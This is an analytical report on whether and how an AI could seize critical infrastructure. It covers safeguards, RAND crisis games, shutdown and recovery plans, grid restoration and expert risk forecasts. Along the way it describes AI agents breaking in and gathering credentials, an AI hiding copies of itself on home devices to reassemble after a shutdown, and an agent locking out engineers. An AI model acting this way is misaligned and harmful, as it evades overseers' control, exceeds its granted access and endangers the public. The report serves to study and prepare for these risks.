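Governments have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is a political commitment, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. The United States, Britain and France have made similar promises. The Senate committee's draft would go further by banning AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the Arms Control Association notes that it omits a proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. Verification is the hardest part, because satellites can count missile silos but outsiders cannot see whether command software requires human approval.

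| Rule | Legal force | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidance on industrial AI | Advice | No public audits |
| Five Eyes guidance on agents | Advice | A survey of companies' confidence |
| EU AI Act, infrastructure duties | Law, from December 2027 | None possible yet |
| American grid security standards | Law, with fines | Audits and published penalties |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Pentagon, which can revise it | Mostly not public |
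| US–China nuclear statement | Political promise | Outsiders can't verify it |

### Which layers survive commercial and military pressure

The argument that layered protection makes a takeover implausible is strong where the layers are physical. To wreck a country's power stations, an AI would have to defeat relays, trip systems and interlocks at each one. Many of these have their own sensors, and only a person with a key can override some of them. Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University argues in HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* (2026) that AI should supplement rather than replace these traditional controls, and that a person must be able to override the machine's speed when it matters. A utility that followed this advice could survive a badly misaligned AI dispatcher with little lasting damage.

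The opposing case is that companies and armies remove layers because layers slow them down, as Swissgrid did with human approval. Utilities adopted remote configuration to reduce staff travel. In the United States, the office that oversees weapons testing has lost half its staff, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The Pentagon wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page plan that stresses speed, scale and low cost. The article mentions no requirement for human control, although a page of deadlines may not include one even if it exists.

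Commercial pressure weakens some safeguards more than others. Human approval takes time every day, and strict network separation slows every repair and update, so managers have a constant reason to weaken both. A relay costs almost nothing on a normal day and protects a generator worth millions, so the generator's owner and insurer both want to keep it. Regulators sometimes add protection too, usually after a disaster. The 2003 blackout led Congress to make grid reliability standards compulsory, and they took effect in 2007. Most likely, then, the grid's equipment will stay well protected, but fewer people will be in a position to stop an AI from interfering with the power supply.

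Militaries have no equivalent of an insurer pressing them to add safeguards to weapons. A delay that protects civilians or friendly aircraft may also let an enemy fire first, so a safeguard often endangers the people using the weapon. Commanders still have reason to want reliable control, since a weapon that attacks the wrong side is useless to them, but they must weigh this against an opponent's speed, which they can't observe and may overestimate.

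## Regaining control: exercises and emergency planning

If the safeguards fail, people have to take the systems back from the AI or manage without them. Nobody has had to do this on a large scale, so researchers have asked officials to rehearse it and have drawn up plans. Engineers, however, have restarted power grids many times, once after hackers had tried to prevent it.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

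*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis game that RAND ran four times, with different groups, over two months from spring 2025. Each group spent two hours playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun taking over factories. They have no known motive and don't communicate.

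Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, seven were current or former heads of government bodies or their equivalents, and ten were other current or former government staff. The mix varied by group. One had a single official and 11 analysts, while another had only people with government experience.

The players' advice depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that might include China. If an AI had acted alone, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and cooperate with it at the same time, so a wrong guess about the attacker in the first few days could make the right response much harder later.

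Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over. In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. Every group also wanted to switch off selected machines but doubted that the government could. It would need to know where the machines were and get help from their manufacturers, some of which were abroad. In two groups, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy suspect machines, since the recovery might depend on some of them.

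Three main needs came out of these discussions: quick attribution, infrastructure with backups that the attacker hasn't compromised, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. The need for attribution partly reflects the game's design, because the script withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn. But the players' discovery that their responses were incompatible is useful whatever the script. Revealing the attacker's identity after a week was also optimistic. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) finds that it took two months to fully understand the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, and OpenAI needed months to discover some of its own agents' break-ins.

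Games like these are good at finding gaps in preparation. If experienced officials don't know which machines they could switch off, someone should find out, even if the crisis never happens. But the games can't be used to estimate how likely such a crisis is, because RAND wrote a rogue AI into all four. They also can't show whether a response would work, because RAND decided the AI's moves in advance and nothing the players did could stop it. RAND may give later groups a way to trace the attack quickly, which would show how much that changes their choices.

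### Plans for a loss-of-control emergency

Governments and companies lack much of what an emergency plan would need. In their study of emergency preparedness, Somani and colleagues found no shared framework for recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that firewalls and malware detection may not contain an AI system, especially if it gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend regular drills at AI companies and better tracking of computing resources, and say governments should consider making companies report incidents.

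*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) lists deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Developers have two days under the European Union's voluntary code to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 24 hours in California when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines help only once the developer knows about the incident. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and guidelines issued that September set out four levels of severity. But Zhang and colleagues note that China's existing rules mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

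The US government's AI Action Plan leaves questions about implementation and legal authority open, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American authorities could not lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly. International action would be even slower. Chatham House, a London research institute, suggests that existing international bodies prepare protocols in advance, which they could use without waiting for states to negotiate a treaty.

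*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses to accidents and to an AI that is working against people. In an accident, such as many agents reacting to each other faster than anyone can follow, automatic circuit-breakers would separate the systems and later reset, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. Against a hostile AI, authorities would take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

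| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| Class 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting of national networks | Shutdown of networks and computing sites |
| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across borders | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic harm |

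Gruetzemacher suggests taking a step when the damage from the incident reaches roughly the damage that the step itself would do. In practice, officials would also have to allow for their uncertainty. Suppose that switching off a region's data centres would cost $5 billion and would certainly stop an AI that was about to do $50 billion of damage. If p is the chance that the AI really is out of control, the shutdown is worthwhile when

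p × 50 > 5

which means when p is above 10%. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers had prepared so well that the shutdown cost only $2 billion, officials could act at 4%. Gruetzemacher recommends such preparation partly because it would make leaders more willing to act. But if officials always acted at 4%, 24 out of 25 shutdowns would be false alarms, and people might stop tolerating them.

Stopping the AI is only the first stage, because it may return when the restrictions end. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI hides pieces of itself on home devices, along with a program that follows the news and reassembles the AI once the authorities relax. The reassembled AI would run very slowly, but it would have learned from its first attempt.

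The framework does not explain how to detect an incident and verify what it is, although responders need this information to choose between its two kinds of response. Automatic disconnection also has dangers, as when the data centres in northern Virginia left the grid together.

For an AI that has already spread around the world, the options are much worse. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three last resorts that the United States might try alone:

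- **Nuclear explosions at high altitude** could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Strong coverage of the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 of them, a windowless metal-clad building would weaken the pulse tenfold, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
- **A global internet shutdown** would probably be incomplete, because the network has so many alternative routes, and it would cut off services that people need.
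- **A specialised AI that hunts the rogue one** is still speculative and might itself escape control.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention far more important. This worst case assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers.

### How Ukraine restored power in 2015

The hackers who attacked three Ukrainian electricity companies in December 2015 opened breakers at more than 50 substations, then tried to stop the companies from closing them. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that they corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, which it calls "blowing the bridges". They also wiped computers, set backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls.

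*Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* (Behr and Sobczak, 2016) reports that crews still restored power by hand within six hours, using Soviet-era controls that the substations had kept. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway, who investigated the attack and helped write the E-ISAC analysis, give most of the credit to the operators' skill. They say people often mistake the quick restoration for a successful defence. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the companies were still running substations by hand more than two months later, and Lee and Conway say the companies went without automation for almost a year.

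The same method should work against an AI. Once a crew has switched a substation to local control, commands sent over the network have no effect, however clever the sender is. The main limit is the number of crews. Suppose a company has 20 crews and each needs two hours per substation, including travel. They could restore 50 substations in six hours, but 500 would take 50 hours without rest. E-ISAC rates the Ukrainian attack's effect on the national power system as low, so that attack is weak evidence about how a country would recover from a much larger one.

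Attackers can also scale up an attack more easily than a company can train new crews. Lee and Conway report that in 2015 a group of hackers needed 20 people and 45 minutes to do work that its software did in 45 seconds a year later.

### Restarting a grid from nothing

Ukraine's crews could reconnect their substations to a national grid that was still running, but after a total blackout engineers have to restart the grid itself, a process called a black start. Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Engineers begin with a station that can start itself, often a hydroelectric plant or a gas turbine with its own diesel generator. They use it to power a line to a larger station, start that station, and add customers in small blocks. Too large a block would pull the frequency down and could make the generators disconnect. Engineers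 build several separate islands of supply this way, then join them.

Power from neighbouring grids makes a restart much quicker. After the Iberian blackout in 2025, Spain was receiving power from France within about 11 minutes and from Morocco within about half an hour. Even so, operators needed until around four the next morning to restore the Spanish transmission grid. When a storm blacked out South Australia in 2016, both of the black-start services that the grid operator had paid for failed, and operators restarted the state's grid with power from neighbouring Victoria. An attack that also blacked out the neighbours would remove this help. For such a case, British rules say that by the end of 2026 the grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days.

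A hostile AI that still controlled a few breakers could do a lot of damage during a black start, because a small island of supply can collapse if one large block of customers connects at the wrong time. Crews would need to cut the AI's access before they began. But they would also choose which lines to power first, so if they knew which data centres the AI was using, they could leave those until last.

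### How long an AI could run without people

Data centres typically store enough diesel for one to three days, after which they need deliveries. Chips would last much longer. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, at least 220 of them because of faults in the chips or their memory. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year. At that rate, half of the original chips would still be working after seven years.

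The equipment around the chips needs attention much sooner. Cooling pumps leak, coal stations use up their stocks in weeks, and storm-damaged power lines stay down until someone repairs them. To expand, an AI would also need new chips, and the most advanced ones require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

A much smaller system could last longer. One server can run a capable open-weight model, and solar panels and batteries might power it for years with little maintenance. The need for human labour therefore limits how large an independent AI could be, but may not ensure that people could eliminate it.

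An AI can also depend on people who haven't agreed to help it. A technician who replaces a broken server usually doesn't know what it was running, and a fuel company delivers to customers who pay. Such people could stop the AI by withholding their work, but only if they knew what it was doing and agreed to act. RAND's extinction study listed the ability to run without human maintenance as a requirement for killing everyone, but an AI could hold a city's grid for a week without that ability if unsuspecting suppliers kept it running.

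### When robots do the repairs

Some utilities already use robots to inspect substations. Repairs are harder to automate because they vary more, and the last few to be automated would matter most. Suppose a power station needs 1,000 repairs a year. If robots can do 99% of them, people still have to do one about every five weeks. If robots can do 99.9%, people have to do only one a year. The station could then run for months without people, if the robots could also repair each other and get spare parts.

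People would probably lose their ability to recover long before an AI gained that independence. A company whose robots did 99% of repairs would have little reason to employ hundreds of technicians, and the few it kept would have little practice. They might be able to handle the ten difficult repairs a year, but not to visit 50 substations in one night. Until the AI became independent, neither it nor people could run the grid for long without the other.

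Gruetzemacher suggests making robots depend on regularly renewed permission from computers that people control, with hardware that stops a robot when its permission expires. A company using such robots would have to decide how long each permission lasts. If it lasted an hour, a hijacked robot would soon stop, but so would every repair robot in a blackout that cut off the computers issuing permission. Month-long permissions could keep the repair robots working through the blackout, but would also give a hijacked robot more time to operate. Engineers could carry new permissions to the robots by hand, as long as the company still employed enough engineers to reach them.

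## Expert surveys and forecasts of an AI takeover

There have been no AI takeovers from which to calculate a probability, so researchers have asked experts for their opinions. The main surveys cover human extinction, permanent disempowerment or mass death from AI by any route. That could include a pandemic that someone engineered with an AI's help, but not an AI's seizure of one city's power grid. The published figures therefore don't measure the probability of a Skynet scenario, which could be higher or lower.

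### What AI researchers were asked

The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers took part in October 2023. Those asked about extinction saw one of three versions of the question, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results.

| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | People who answered | Median | Mean |
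|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers about "future AI advances" ranged from 0% to 70%.

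The medians are also inconsistent. Any catastrophe caused by an inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, but the 2022 survey produced the same medians, which suggests the wording caused the difference. A specific cause may be easier to imagine and so seem more likely. If so, a direct question about Skynet, which most people can picture from the films, might produce inflated estimates.

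AI Impacts also asked which of eleven traits at least some leading AI systems would have in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. Arguably, this trait appeared less than three years after the survey, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began collecting access and credentials for their group.

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in late October 2025. The most frequently quoted figures therefore come from researchers who had not yet seen AI agents break into companies.

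*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the experts least familiar with AI safety are also the least worried about catastrophe. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to study them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known individuals' estimates of the probability of "doom", from 10–20% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, but warns that many of these estimates have no time limit and that "doom" can mean several different outcomes.

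Kauk put the question about future AI advances to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and 88% of their answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause. But 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating published opinions. Treating their answers as new evidence would count those opinions twice.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

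Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, had superforecasters and subject experts debate the greatest threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* reports that the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the experts put it at 3%. The medians for an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period were about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among experts.

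The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of severe harm to humanity from AI and the concerned group giving 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

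Time alone won't show which group was right. Suppose an observer in 2023 thought the two groups equally likely to be correct. If 2100 arrived without a catastrophe, the observer should still give the concerned group a 44% chance of having been right:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9988) ≈ 0.44

A catastrophe would settle the matter almost completely, but too late to be useful.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answers new questions every few months. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it estimated the likelihood of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two speeds of AI progress.

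| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Figures like these are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the same panel, drew complaints because a report had presented one result as the probability of rapid progress. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say rapid progress had happened. The institute corrected the wording.

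### Infrastructure failures and smaller disasters

On a question closer to the Skynet scenario, the same panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The causes forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

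Experts thought that if such an event happened, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance it would come by 2035. Multiplying these by the 62% chance of it happening at all gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

The threshold of 50 deaths is low enough that either Boeing 737 MAX crash would have passed it if the faulty software had been AI. The event also doesn't have to involve a machine resisting its operators, so most of the 62% probably represents malfunctions and hijacks. The superforecasters were more worried than the experts about this kind of event, although superforecasters surveyed in 2022 were much less worried than experts about extinction. Different people answered different questions, but the pattern fits a belief that AI accidents are likely and that people will usually contain them.

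Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures for the next few years in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists in AI risk estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from the risks they knew best, then revised their answers after seeing the other specialists' answers. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of another kind.

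| Cause of catastrophe by 2030 | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |

The 17% covers a single cause, yet it slightly exceeds the 16% that the other panel's answers imply for AI events of every kind, including those that kill only 50 people. Saeri and colleagues included harms that are hard to count, such as the collapse of democracy, which may explain part of the gap. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Their scale gives "multiple countries without power" as an example of catastrophic damage to infrastructure. Read literally, that would cover the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which lasted less than a day in most places.

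The research and consulting firm Gartner has made the most specific prediction about infrastructure. IT Brief Australia's *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power* (2026) reports the firm's forecast that a misconfigured AI could shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. In Gartner's example, a model misclassifies ordinary changes in demand as instability and disconnects whole regions. The cause might be a faulty update or "a misplaced decimal".

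Gartner's forecast is about a malfunction, not an AI that has goals opposed to people's or resists being stopped. The article gives no probability or method, and a prediction that something "could" happen can't turn out to be wrong. Gartner also sells advice to the companies it is warning. Small faults have started large blackouts without AI, so the scenario is plausible, but the forecast adds little evidence about how likely it is.

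### Carlsmith's six stages

The reasoning behind Joe Carlsmith's estimate is clearer than that behind any survey result. In a report first circulated in 2021, he divided the path to an AI takeover by 2070 into six stages and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Stage | Probability | All stages so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities | 65% | 65% |
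| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. The 14% for the first four stages is a closer match for a Skynet scenario than the final figure, because it includes cases where machines do enormous harm in pursuit of power but people eventually stop them. It still isn't a direct estimate, because the damage could come from theft or fraud without any control of infrastructure, and an attack on one city could cost far less than $1 trillion.

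Dividing the question into stages shows where people disagree, but reviewers who worked through the same stages still reached very different overall estimates. David Thorstad's was below 0.001%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put his above 77%.

### Why multiplying stages can mislead

A chain of stages magnifies small differences of opinion. If each of the four links in a Skynet scenario (an opposed goal, access, failed safeguards and failed recovery) has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is

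0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.8%

At 60% per link, it is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 13%

Doubling each of the four estimates makes their product 16 times as large. Few people could confidently say whether their evidence about safeguards supports 30% or 60%, so a precise-looking result can rest on a lot of guesswork.

Causes shared by the links raise the chance of the whole chain further. Suppose there is an even chance that future AI will be very good at planning against people, which would make every link 60% likely, and an even chance that it will be too weak for any link to happen. Each link still has an average chance of 30%, but the whole chain has a chance of about 6.5%, eight times the 0.8% found by multiplying the four averages.

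The statistician Nate Silver made a similar mistake in August 2015. He listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. His win doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, but the popularity that got him past the early hurdles also helped with the later ones. An AI's skill could likewise help it through several of the steps toward a takeover.

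For given individual odds, shared causes make it less likely that at least one of several disasters will happen. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If they overlapped completely, it would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their numbers because the outcomes are probably correlated.

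An estimate can also leave out whole routes to disaster. Someone who pictures a machine that wants to defeat humanity might think it very unlikely and overlook an agent that locks out engineers so it can finish its job. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that estimates of AI risk are incomplete because nobody can assign a probability to an event nobody has imagined.

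Carpenter and colleagues propose a method that American insurers already use for terrorism. The government gives insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, and asks them to estimate their losses. For AI, one team would write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probability and cost. The researchers expect this to reveal neglected dangers and to temper excessive pessimism, because a scenario written out in full may depend on steps that look implausible.

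### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI's abilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. They gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI milestones that were later reached, while the subject experts gave 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*.

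Forecasts over a shorter period were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This error is more worrying for a Skynet scenario because an AI could use hacking to gain access that nobody gave it.

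This record is a good reason to give more weight to rapid progress, and the institute's 2026 estimates show roughly how much difference that makes. Suppose someone gives the slow scenario an 80% chance and the rapid one 20%, ignoring anything in between. The risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is then

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

If sceptics give the rapid scenario a 60% probability because of the forecasting record, their estimate of the risk rises to 6.8%. This large change in their view of speed nearly doubles their estimate but leaves it far below the concerned group's 20%.

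The record doesn't show that the superforecasters were also wrong about risk. A person can underestimate how soon an AI will solve a maths problem and still judge correctly that companies will keep it away from circuit breakers. Similarly, a good record on benchmarks doesn't show that someone can tell whether an AI would act against its operators. The panel's question about an event that kills 50 people will better test judgement about harm, since experts thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had an even chance of happening by 2035.
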